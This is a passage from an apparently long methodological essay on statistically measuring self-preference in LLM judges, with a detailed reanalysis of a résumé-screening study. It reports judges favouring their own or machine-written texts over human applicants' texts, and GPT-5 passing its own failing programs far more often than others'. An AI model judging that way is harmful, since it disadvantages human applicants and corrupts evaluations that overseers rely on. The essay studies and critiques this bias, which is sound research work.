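The estimate of β is unstable when the choices are nearly unanimous. If the judge picks its own text in 998 of 1,000 pairs, β is 6.2, and if it does so in 999, β is 6.9. One verdict moves the estimate by 0.7, more than the whole effect in many studies. The percentages, 99.8% and 99.9%, barely differ, so it is better to report them alongside the coefficient.

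A control can also cause separation when the choices overall are mixed. In the invented data, the judge might have picked its own text in all 600 pairs where that text was better, instead of 570, while still picking the rival's text in 240 of the other 400. The first of the two equations would then have no finite solution, so β and γ would both become infinite.

Firth's penalty, named after the statistician David Firth, keeps the estimates finite. It adds a term to the log-likelihood that favours coefficients for which the data are more informative:

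$$\ell^{*}(\beta)=\ell(\beta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left|I(\beta)\right|$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary log-likelihood, and |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. In a model with only a constant, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a choice to each side. The estimate is then β = ln(1000.5/0.5) = 7.6 for 1,000 choices out of 1,000, and it stays at 0.99 for the original 730 out of 1,000.

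A finite estimate can still be nearly arbitrary. In the modified data with the quality label, the penalty gives β = 3.3, or a 97% chance of picking the judge's own text at equal quality. This figure depends heavily on the half choice added to an empty cell. If a judge became more accurate by accepting 30 more of its own better texts, this estimated chance would rise from 78% to 97%, and the judge would appear far more biased. A likelihood-based interval, unlike the standard error, would show that the data put no upper limit on β.

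When a judge nearly always makes the same choice, the data also contain little information for estimating the effects of the controls. The largest parity gap that Xu and colleagues report against human-written résumés is 98%, so the judge picked the human's text in about 1% of 2,245 pairs, or some 22 times. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer choice per variable, which would allow two controls. Stronger rivals or pairs closer in quality would produce more varied choices. More pairs of the same kind would also help, but slowly.

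### Mixed-effects models

Clustering corrects the standard errors but leaves the coefficients unchanged. A mixed-effects model can instead give each prompt, author or judge its own adjustment, drawn from a normal distribution, and estimate how much they differ. Hou and colleagues used one to analyse 12,249 human choices between answers from 23 models. They entered the features as differences between the two answers, as in a conditional logit, and gave each author model its own random intercept. These intercepts worked as estimates of ability, ranking the models much as the dataset's published Elo ratings did (correlation 0.92).

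If there is only one judge, a random intercept for the author does not separate ability from self-preference, for the same reason that extra rivals do not. Separating them requires verdicts from other judges on the same author's texts. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, has 7,489 verdicts from several judges that rated single responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Its regression includes separate terms for each judge's strictness, each author model's quality, and whether the judge and author belong to the same family. With strictness and quality held fixed, judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable.

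Coefficients from a mixed-effects logistic model are also on a different scale, because of non-collapsibility. They describe the effect within a prompt, which is larger than the effect averaged over prompts. If the prompt adjustments have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, a within-prompt coefficient of 1.27 corresponds to about 0.82 averaged over prompts. A researcher who compares the 1.27 directly with a coefficient from a clustered regression would wrongly conclude that one study found more bias.

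The effect of authorship can also vary between judges. Chae and colleagues' analysis of story-element ratings found no significant self-preference overall, but the ten judges' individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the quality being rated. If the effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one judge in six rates its own selections more than half a point higher, and about one in six rates them more than half a point lower.

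## Choosing the control variables

The meaning of the constant in a conditional logit depends on which controls the researcher includes. The constant will still contain part of the quality gap if a control measures quality poorly, and it will lose part of the self-preference if a control captures what a judge likes about its own writing.

### Word counts and LIWC scores

Xu and colleagues took most of their controls from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up each word of a text in dictionaries and calculates the share of words in each category. They used total length and the shares of long words, personal pronouns, verbs, adjectives, and function words such as prepositions and conjunctions. They also used four composite scores: Analytic (formal, logical wording), Clout (confidence), Authentic (open, personal wording), and Tone (the balance of positive and negative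 emotion).

LIWC's makers do not publish the exact formulas, but Analytic builds on an index that Pennebaker and colleagues (2014) described in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*. With each category as a percentage of the text's words, it is

$$30+\text{articles}+\text{prepositions}-\text{pronouns}-\text{auxiliary verbs}-\text{conjunctions}-\text{adverbs}-\text{negations}$$

"I am good at working with customers" has two prepositions, one pronoun and one auxiliary verb in seven words, so it scores 30. "Experience in customer service with a focus on satisfaction" has three prepositions and one article in nine words, so it scores 74. The second phrase is hardly more informative, but it has more nouns and no "I am". Pennebaker and colleagues found that students whose admission essays scored higher later earned better grades, but this doesn't show that readers rated those essays higher.

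Xu and colleagues consider these features plausibly related to how well a résumé conveys information. Their tables omit the controls' coefficients, so readers cannot tell which controls mattered. Their human annotators rated summaries for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality. Correlating such ratings with the LIWC scores would test the controls directly.

The link between length and quality depends on the task. Hou and colleagues estimated it for human readers in two collections of scientific answers. In SciArena, the larger collection, a one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In ResearchQA, which has only 169 comparisons, the same increase raised the chance by 21.4 points. Hou and colleagues think that differences in the readers, the procedure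 and the answers probably explain the contrast. It may also arise because every ResearchQA pair came from the same two models and the regression had no term for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of that model's other strengths.

LLM judges may value length differently from people. On ResearchQA, three of the four judges that Hou and colleagues tested favoured longer answers, by 5.9 to 11.2 points. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while people did not. A regression on a judge's verdicts estimates how much weight that judge gives to length, so adjusting for length removes the judge's whole response to it, whether or not the extra words improve the text.

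### Similarity to a source document

The other controls in the résumé study are ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measure how closely one text matches another. Xu and colleagues compared each summary with the rest of the résumé.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the résumé has "managed a team of five bank tellers" and the summary has "managed five tellers", the sequence includes all three of the summary's words (a precision of 1) and three of the résumé's seven (a recall of 0.43). The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.60. A summary with "supervised cashiers" instead would score zero, although it means much the same.

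BERTScore allows for paraphrase. A language model such as BERT converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the token's meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities. The standard software cuts off inputs after about 500 tokens, so the end of a long résumé would not affect the score.

Neither ROUGE-L nor BERTScore tracks human ratings closely. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested both on news summaries that experts had rated. Among summaries of the same article, the average correlation with the ratings was about 0.17 for ROUGE-L and 0.23 for BERTScore. Both measures compared each summary with a human-written one, which is a better standard than the full source.

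Similarity to the source also favours text that a model generated from that source. The models in the résumé study wrote their summaries from the rest of the résumé, while applicants could mention aims and traits that appear nowhere else. For example, one applicant's summary opens with a wish to work in customer service, while GPT-4o's version lists the applicant's languages, degree and former jobs, all of which appear elsewhere in the résumé. The similarity scores therefore partly reflect how each summary was written.

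The judge in that study received only the two summaries, so it could not compare them with the résumé. Any link between its verdict and a summary's similarity to the résumé must come from something else, such as the number of concrete details or the summary's length. A 50-word summary copied in order from a 700-word résumé has a combined ROUGE-L score of only 0.13, while an 80-word summary copied the same way scores 0.21.

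Hou and colleagues used BERTScore differently, to measure how much of one answer's content was missing from the other. On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points among human readers, and by much more among all four LLM judges. On ResearchQA, this difference had no significant effect on human choices.

### How leaderboards adjusted for length and style

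Leaderboards adjusted for length and formatting before the résumé study did. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a model's score by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length, then calculated each model's win rate with the length term set to zero. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest, because its standard judge and baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023.

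Chatbot Arena introduced "style control" in August 2024. Style control added differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry regression used to calculate the ratings. Length had by far the largest coefficient. The site made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

Both leaderboards treat style as a nuisance variable, which makes sense if the aim is to rank models as though they all wrote in the same format. But in a study of self-preference, the judge's liking for a certain style may be part of the effect being measured.

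### Proxies for quality and routes of the bias

Some controls are proxies for quality. Others are mediators, features through which authorship affects the verdict. For example, style is a mediator if a judge writes in a certain style and prefers any text in that style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggests shared style and shared preferences for kinds of evidence as possible reasons for the self-preference it found.

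Suppose the two texts are equally good, but the judge's own text is one unit more familiar to it. Each unit of familiarity adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the judge picks a text, and the judge's own text gets another 0.1 for reasons other than familiarity. Without a control for familiarity, the constant is 0.6, so the judge picks its own text 65% of the time. With the control, the constant is 0.1, so the judge would pick its own text 52% of the time if both texts were equally familiar.

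Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Because the texts are equally good, the full 0.6 counts as self-preference. An applicant who competes against the judge's own text loses 65% of the time, and it makes no difference to the applicant that familiarity causes most of the losses. The 0.1 is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether anything other than familiarity contributes.

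| Control | What it may capture | Effect of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating or checked answer | Quality | Removes the quality gap, as far as the measurement is accurate |
| Position in the prompt | A cause of the verdict unrelated to quality | Removes the effect of order |
| Length | Extra information, or the judge's taste for long texts | Removes both |
| LIWC scores and formatting | Clarity, or the judge's own style | Removes both |
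| Predictability to the judge | Fluency, or familiarity | Removes some of the quality gap and some of the self-preference |
| The judge's own quality score | The verdict itself | Removes most of the effect under study |

Many controls are partly proxies for quality and partly mediators of self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 chose between its own summaries and those of Llama 3.3 70B, Xu and colleagues found a parity gap of 69 percentage points without their controls and 15.5 points with them. If the controls mainly measure clarity, most of the original gap was a real difference in quality, but if they mainly measure DeepSeek's style, the regression has removed most of the self-preference. We can't tell from the coefficients which is true, so it is best to report the estimate with and without the style controls, and to measure quality separately with human ratings.

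### Predictability and human votes

The best-studied candidate for a mediator is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability.

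Wataoka and colleagues tested whether low perplexity explains self-preference. For each judge, they calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers to each Chatbot Arena question and sorted the pairs into bins by that difference. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge preferred the first answer with how often human voters did. The human votes are needed because clear writing may be both better and easier to predict.

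Four judges (two Vicuna models, Koala 13B and an Open Assistant model) responded to perplexity more strongly than the human voters did. For these judges, the win rate at a given difference in perplexity was similar whether or not the pair contained the judge's own answer. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that judges favour their own text because it is familiar, and that they favour other models' text just as much when it is equally familiar.

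This evidence does not cover GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexity values were unavailable. Among the models with perplexity values, only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B had a substantial gap. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same strong response to perplexity in further tests, but Chatbot Arena had no votes on those models' own answers, so the tests could not connect that response to self-preference.

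The comparison within bins also matches answers on predictability but not on quality. If a judge's own answers were worse than other equally predictable answers, similar win rates would hide a preference for its own. In the cases that Wataoka and colleagues examined, GPT-4's disagreements with people often concerned style rather than factual errors. Asked to list blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 may have favoured the caution itself, and perplexity might not fully capture such a preference.

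Other results also suggest that perplexity is not the whole explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compare answers in different languages. The correlation between the judges' preferences and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judges were more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

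Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity because the judges did not significantly favour their own sets of story elements, which should have been the most familiar to them. This argument is weaker for prose, which a judge may recognise much more easily than a selection from a common list.

### Comparisons within matched bins

A researcher can also compare texts with similar values of a feature, which avoids assuming that the feature has a linear effect. Pombal and colleagues did this with nine open-weight judges, dividing all the texts each judge evaluated into four equal groups by perplexity. Within each group, they recalculated the ratio of the judges' leniency towards their own texts to leniency towards unrelated models' texts. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

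In the group with the lowest perplexity, where both programs were highly predictable, judges were still more lenient towards their own code, with a ratio of 1.48 on the programming tests of LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 on the medical conversations of HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on the checkable instructions of IFEval (0.89 to 1.03), so only the programming result is strong evidence of a cause other than low perplexity.

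Even in that result, the match is only approximate, because a judge's own programs may be the most predictable ones within the lowest group. The interval is probably too narrow, like those for the study's other LiveCodeBench figures, and the result does not apply directly to pairwise choices.

The other groups contained few of the judges' own texts. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.63 in the third group, with an interval from 0 to 44.17, and zero in the group with the highest perplexity. These figures provide almost no evidence about self-preference at higher perplexity.

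The same researchers tested another possible mediator, whether judges recognised their own text, by asking each judge whether it had written a given program. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge had written and identified as its own, and 0.72 for those it had written but did not identify. Adjusting for recognition would therefore remove much of the effect. The difference between the ratios does not prove that recognition causes leniency, because judges may both claim and approve programs that look good to them.

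Length gave a different pattern, with a ratio on LiveCodeBench of 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest this is because long texts are harder to evaluate. A single length term in a regression would miss this difference, because it lets length affect the verdict but not the size of the self-preference.

They also checked whether strong models simply make errors that are harder to spot. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures but only about 2% of other models'. When they grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges evaluated them, the ratio of these two rates stayed between 7 and 15 in every group containing GPT-5's failures except the easiest, where it was zero. This control is slightly flawed because GPT-5 is one of the 12 judges, so its own errors help determine which programs count as hard. A cleaner comparison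 used 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs failed. On these, GPT-5 was 5.45 times as likely to pass its own program (3.07 to 12.80).

### How a noisy proxy leaves a false bias

An inaccurate control leaves part of the quality gap in place, even if it measures only quality. Suppose a judge has no self-preference, and its log-odds of choosing its own text are 0.8 times q, the true quality of its text minus that of the other text. The gap q varies from pair to pair and averages 1 unit. The researcher cannot observe q and instead controls for a proxy w, which equals q plus random noise that averages zero.

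The proxy's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in quality:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the reliability is 0.25, three quarters of the variation is noise. A difference of one unit in the proxy then corresponds to an average difference of only a quarter of a unit in true quality. In a linear approximation, the regression gives the proxy a slope of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 instead of 0.8. Both q and w average 1, so the constant is

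$$0.8\times 1-0.2\times 1=0.6$$

Although the judge responds only to quality, it appears to favour its own text at equal quality, choosing it 65% of the time. The familiarity example gave the same constant, but there the texts were equally good and the constant reflected only self-preference.

For any slope γ and average quality gap m, the false bias is

$$\gamma\,m\,(1-\rho)$$

The table applies this formula to the example. The correlation between the proxy and true quality is the square root of the reliability.

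| Correlation with true quality | Reliability | False constant | Apparent rate of choosing own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 54% |

BERTScore's correlation of 0.23 with expert ratings would put it near the top row. The ratings are noisy, so its correlation with true quality is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to remove most of the gap.

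A logistic regression gives a slightly different result because of non-collapsibility. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 1, the constant in the example is about 0.56 instead of 0.60.

Combining several proxies helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four such proxies, each with a reliability of 0.25, raises the reliability to 0.57 and lowers the false constant to 0.34. LIWC features are unlikely to help this much, because they all count words and will often miss the same things, such as whether a claim is convincing.

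If the researcher knows the reliability, they can divide the slope by it to get 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8, and the constant becomes 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The researcher can estimate the reliability by having two people rate both texts in every pair. If the two people's errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their rating differences equals the reliability of one person's rating differences.

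The correction fails if the errors depend on authorship. For example, if the proxy is similarity to a source and the judge's text came from that source, the proxy might overstate the judge's advantage. Suppose it does so by 1 unit in every pair, so that the average of w is 2 instead of 1. The constant is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 without the correction and 0.8 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 with it, so the correction makes an unbiased judge look strongly biased against its own text.

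### How large an unmeasured gap would have to be

No set of controls is complete, but a researcher can calculate how much unmeasured quality would explain the whole constant. If the judge has no self-preference, the constant is the log-odds that it picks its own text on quality alone when the measured features are equal. In the résumé study, GPT-4o had a constant of 2.305 against human-written summaries, so quality alone would have to lead it to pick its own summary about 91% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 had a constant of 0.242 against GPT-4o's summaries, which corresponds to about 56%.

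| | GPT-4o against humans | DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2.305 | 0.242 |
| Rate at which an unbiased judge would have to choose the text | 91% | 56% |
| Unmeasured quality gap, if one unit adds 0.8 | 2.9 units | 0.30 units |
| Total quality gap, if the controls have a reliability of 0.25 | 3.8 units | 0.40 units |

The last two rows borrow the slope and reliability from the invented example. On that scale, an unbiased judge would pick the better of two texts 69% of the time if they differed by one unit. Two capable models could easily differ by 0.4 units, so the DeepSeek result is weak evidence of self-preference. Explaining the GPT-4o result without self-preference would require a much larger gap, which is harder to believe but possible, since some applicants write short or careless summaries.

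A researcher could narrow the range by selecting pairs whose measured features are nearly equal and asking people which text is better. If people chose GPT-4o's summaries in 60% of these pairs, and an unbiased judge would do the same, quality would account for 0.41 of the 2.305, leaving 1.90.

### When the features barely overlap

The constant describes pairs in which the measured features do not differ, but such pairs may be rare. Suppose the judge's text is 60 words longer than the rival's in half the pairs and 100 words longer in the other half. The judge picks its own text 80% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. Extrapolating to equal length gives a rate of 54% if the log-odds are linear in the length difference, but 72% if they are linear in its square. Both models fit the data exactly, so the apparent bias depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with these data.

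Poor overlap also makes the estimate imprecise. In a linear approximation, adding one control multiplies the variance of the constant by

$$1+\left(\frac{\text{average difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the difference}}\right)^2$$

The average difference here is 80 words and the standard deviation is 20, so the variance of the estimate is 17 times as large. A study of 1,000 such pairs is about as informative as one of 59 pairs without this problem.

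Overlap was a problem in the résumé study too. Xu and colleagues told the models to write between 30 and 80 words, close to the range of the middle half of the human summaries, which was 32 to 84 words. But the prompt also asked for a single sentence. An output that met both requirements would have a sentence of at least 30 words, whereas three quarters of the human summaries averaged 24 words per sentence or fewer. Controlling for sentence length would therefore mean comparing GPT-4o's summaries with a small and unusual group of human ones.

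Before running any regression, the researcher can plot each control's difference across pairs to see whether enough pairs lie near zero. If few do, the analysis can be restricted to those pairs, but the result then applies only to texts like them. It is usually better to collect new texts with the same limits on length and format for every author.

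## The résumé-screening study worked through

Xu and colleagues fitted their conditional logit to choices between summaries of the same résumé. In the latest version, revised in 2026, their main result is an adjusted gap of 67% to 82% favouring the judge's own summary over a human's, for the six larger models tested. The range depends on what the judge could read, how the controls performed and how the researchers coded the self indicator.

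### How the experiment ran

The texts came from 2,484 anonymous résumés on LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Job seekers in 24 occupations wrote them before LLMs were in wide use. Of these résumés, 2,245 had a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each read every résumé with that paragraph removed and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

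Each model then judged its own summary against the applicant's. It saw the two in random order and had to answer A or B. Three of the models also compared their own summaries with each other's. The judges were told to choose based on skills and experience, but the prompt didn't specify a job.

The study showed each pair in only one order, so there is no way to calculate how often a judge would have reversed its verdict if the order were swapped. This matters most for the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, which picked its own summary 48.4% of the time. Either a judge with no preference or one that always answered A would produce about that rate.

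The table gives the latest version's gaps against human-written summaries, in percentage points. The adjusted gaps come from the regression that controls for LIWC scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L. The last two columns come from a robustness check in which the models only reworded the applicant's own summary.

| Judge | Raw gap, new summary | Adjusted gap, new summary | Raw gap, reworded summary | Adjusted gap, reworded summary |
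|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 | −5.9 |

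GPT-4o picked its own summary in 98.8% of pairs and the human one in 1.2%, a difference of about 98 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe this gap as the judge being 98% more likely to pick its own text, but it was about 82 times as likely to do so.

The gaps are smaller and less consistent against other models. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 68.5 points (15.5 after adjusting for the controls) and to GPT-4o's by 27.7 points (12.0 adjusted). GPT-4o preferred its own summaries to LLaMA's by 45.0 points (4.9 adjusted), but it preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39.1 points (17.9 adjusted). LLaMA showed almost no preference between its own summaries and those of either other model.

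These results suggest that much of the gap against human writers is not specific to the judge's own text. Judges may prefer machine text in general, or the machine summaries may be better, but the study did not test either explanation directly because no judge compared another model's summary with a human's.

### Whether the content was held constant

Xu and colleagues argue that each pair holds the content constant because both summaries describe the same candidate. But the model that wrote one of the summaries could pick the best facts from the whole résumé, and the judge sees only the two summaries.

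For example, the appendix includes a bank teller's résumé in which the applicant's own summary mentions fast-paced work and a wish to gain experience and recognition. The applicant's 15 years in banking appear only near the end of the résumé, in a part that a model writing a new summary would see but the judge would not. Since the prompt is about skills and experience, even a judge unaffected by authorship should prefer a summary that gives the 15 years.

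The length limit did not make the two summaries in a pair equally long. Xu and colleagues describe lengths for only one model, GPT-4o-mini, in an earlier version of the paper. Its summaries had a median of 66 words, while the applicants' summaries had a median of 50. Its shortest summary had 49 words, so in about half of the pairs the applicant's summary was shorter or about the same length.

The controls do not count relevant facts, such as a degree or a long career, which can matter to an employer without changing a LIWC score much.

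The rewording check removes most of this problem. Each model had to improve the clarity and wording of the human summary without changing the applicant's experience and qualifications. GPT-4o's raw gap fell from 97.6 to 79.2 points. In log-odds, its preference fell by about half, from 4.41 to 2.15. GPT-4-turbo's fell much less, from 3.32 to 3.08.

Extra facts may not account for all of the part that disappeared. A reworded summary keeps some of the applicant's phrases, so it is less typical of the model's writing, and a judge that favoured its own style would favour it less. The part that remained may not be bias either, since the models were told to make the text clearer and may have succeeded. Xu and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic writing help improved job seekers' writing and increased hiring.

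The comparisons between models changed even more. GPT-4o had preferred its own new summaries to LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 45 points, but it preferred LLaMA's reworded summaries to its own by about 49 points. Only the writing task had changed. A fixed preference for its own writing cannot explain this reversal, so GPT-4o must have been responding to something in the texts, such as how thoroughly each model had reworked the original.

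Showing the judge the full résumé with each summary would be a better test of the original claim. Both sides would then contain the same facts, and a summary could win only by presenting them better or by matching the judge's preferences.

### The human labels

The study also measured quality in a way that does not depend on word counts. Eighteen people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, compared pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. Three of the six kinds of comparison paired a model's summary with a human's, and the other three paired summaries from two different models. Three people worked on each kind, and each person judged 30 pairs, rating both summaries before choosing the better one.

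GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B picked their own summaries over the human ones even where people preferred the human version. An earlier version of the paper reported this as an equal-opportunity gap of 100% for all three, which adds little to the raw rates. A judge that picks its own text in 98.8% of all pairs has about a 70% chance of doing so in every one of 30 random pairs. If it does, its equal-opportunity gap will be 100% whatever the labels are, provided that people preferred each side at least once. The result therefore depends on the pairs in which people chose the human summary. Each judge has at most 30 of these, and some of the labels may be wrong.

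The people also had a different task from the judges. They could open the original résumé and had to choose the summary that represented it more effectively. The judges had only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. A person who checked the résumé might reject a polished summary because it left out the applicant's main job, but a judge could not know about the omission. People had little time to check, though, with about an hour for 32 pairs, including two attention checks, or less than two minutes per pair.

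There are too few labels to draw conclusions about pairs of models. LLaMA's equal-opportunity gap against GPT-4o was 12.94 points, with a 95% interval from −21.89 to 47.27, so LLaMA could have strongly favoured its own summaries or strongly disfavoured them.

Xu and colleagues had earlier published an interval of 12.44 to 13.39 for nearly the same estimate and called it statistically significant. Thirty pairs cannot give such precision. If people preferred each model in half of the pairs and the judge's error rates were near 50%, the margin of error would be roughly

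$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{30}}=0.36$$

or 36 points in either direction, which agrees with the corrected interval. A margin of five points would need about 1,500 labelled pairs. Readers who quote the study should therefore check which version they have. The headline range has also changed, from 68–92% in the 2025 conference abstract by Xu and colleagues to 67–82% in the latest version.

### Coefficients near half the raw log-odds

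The published coefficients have an odd pattern that the study does not discuss. The explanation here is an inference from the published numbers, and Xu and colleagues have not confirmed it.

GPT-4-turbo picked its own summary in 96.5% of pairs. The log-odds of that rate are 3.32, which would be its coefficient without controls, but the published coefficient with controls is 1.616. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding figures are 1.30 and 0.575. Controls can lower a coefficient, but here they would have to lower it by nearly the same factor for all nine judges.

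| Judge | Raw log-odds | Published coefficient | Coefficient divided by raw log-odds | Adjusted gap if the coefficient is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 2.305 | 0.52 | 98% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3.97 | 2.136 | 0.54 | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.87 | 2.092 | 0.54 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.77 | 1.797 | 0.48 | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.41 | 1.653 | 0.48 | 93% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.32 | 1.616 | 0.49 | 92% |
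| Mistral-7B | 1.30 | 0.575 | 0.44 | 52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.44 | 23% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | −0.06 | −0.028 | 0.44 | −3% |

If the controls measured quality, we would expect the reduction to depend on how well each model writes and what each judge values, so it would be surprising for GPT-4o and a one-billion-parameter model to end up with such similar ratios. The ratios for the reworded summaries are also mostly near one half, between about 0.37 and 0.54.

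The standard errors are harder to explain. For 2,245 independent pairs, they should be at least 2/√n, or 0.042, but the published values are 0.030 for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 0.035 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. When GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B judged reworded summaries against other models' summaries, all four standard errors were between 0.029 and 0.032.

Standardising the self indicator before fitting would produce both oddities. Each pair takes up two rows of data, with a 1 for the judge's own text and a 0 for the other, so the indicator's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns 1 and 0 into +1 and −1. The two texts then differ by 2 units instead of 1, so the same choices give a coefficient and a standard error half as large.

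The change of units matters for the self indicator because the formula that converts β into a gap assumes a difference of 1. With a difference of 2, the formula becomes

$$\text{gap}=\frac{e^{2\beta}-1}{e^{2\beta}+1}$$

A reader who has only the published gap g, written as a fraction, can get the same result by computing 2g/(1 + g²). With this formula, DeepSeek-V3's adjusted gap would be 30% instead of 15.5% against LLaMA-3.3-70B, and 24% instead of 12% against GPT-4o.

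Other explanations are possible. The researchers may have deliberately coded the indicator as +1 and −1, in which case the coefficients are correct but the gaps still need the second formula. The controls may have absorbed about half of each preference, although that would not explain the standard errors. A penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero would shrink both the coefficients and the standard errors, but it would normally shrink the most one-sided judges' coefficients by a larger proportion, and those judges have slightly higher ratios than the small models.

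The published log-likelihoods suggest that duplicated data is not the reason the standard errors are small. If each text in a pair has a 50% chance of being chosen, the log-likelihood for 2,245 pairs is −2245 ln 2, or about −1,556. LLaMA-3.2-1B chose almost evenly between the two texts, and the statistical model fitted to its choices has a log-likelihood of −1,547.7. If the software had counted every pair twice, the figure would be near −3,100.

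The latest version defines the variable only as an indicator for whether the judge generated the summary, and does not mention standardising. The fitting code would show whether the variable was standardised. So would a regression for GPT-4-turbo without controls, which must give 3.32 if the indicator is 0 or 1 and 1.66 if it was standardised.

Doubling the coefficients would mean that the controls explained almost none of the preference for machine summaries over human ones, because GPT-4o's gap would go from 97.6% to 98% instead of 81.9%. An unbiased judge would then have to pick GPT-4o's summary 99% of the time on unmeasured quality alone, instead of 91%. That is demanding, but the machine summaries had facts that the human ones lacked, and the controls would not have visibly reduced that advantage. The case for self-preference would therefore not be twice as strong. The controls would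 still matter in comparisons between models, where they would reduce DeepSeek's gap against LLaMA from 68.5% to 30%.

### The prompt and voting remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the judge's preference for its own summaries over human ones. In the first, they instructed the judge not to consider or guess whether a human or an AI wrote the résumés, and to look only at the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote of the judge and two other models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. The table gives the published adjusted gaps in percent, with the values for a doubled coefficient in parentheses.

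| Judge | No remedy | New prompt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 (98) | 61 (89) | 30 (55) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 (97) | 30 (55) | 23 (44) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 (95) | 60 (88) | 29 (54) |

The prompt had a large effect only on LLaMA-3.3-70B. If the coefficients are half the proper size, GPT-4o's gap fell by just nine points and DeepSeek's by seven. The prompt's effect also differs between versions of the paper. An earlier version gave 48% for GPT-4o after the same instruction.

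The researchers designed the prompt to stop judges from using signs of their own authorship, but they did not measure whether the judges recognised their own summaries. The prompt also tells the judge to concentrate on content. A judge that responded by giving less weight to polished wording would show a smaller gap even if it had never recognised its own text.

Voting would reduce the gap in much the same way if the large judge had no bias, so it may only seem more effective. Suppose the large judge always picks the machine summary and each of the two small models picks at random. The machine summary loses only when both small models vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore wins 75% of the time, and the gap drops from 100 points to 50, whether the large judge's choices were all right or all wrong.

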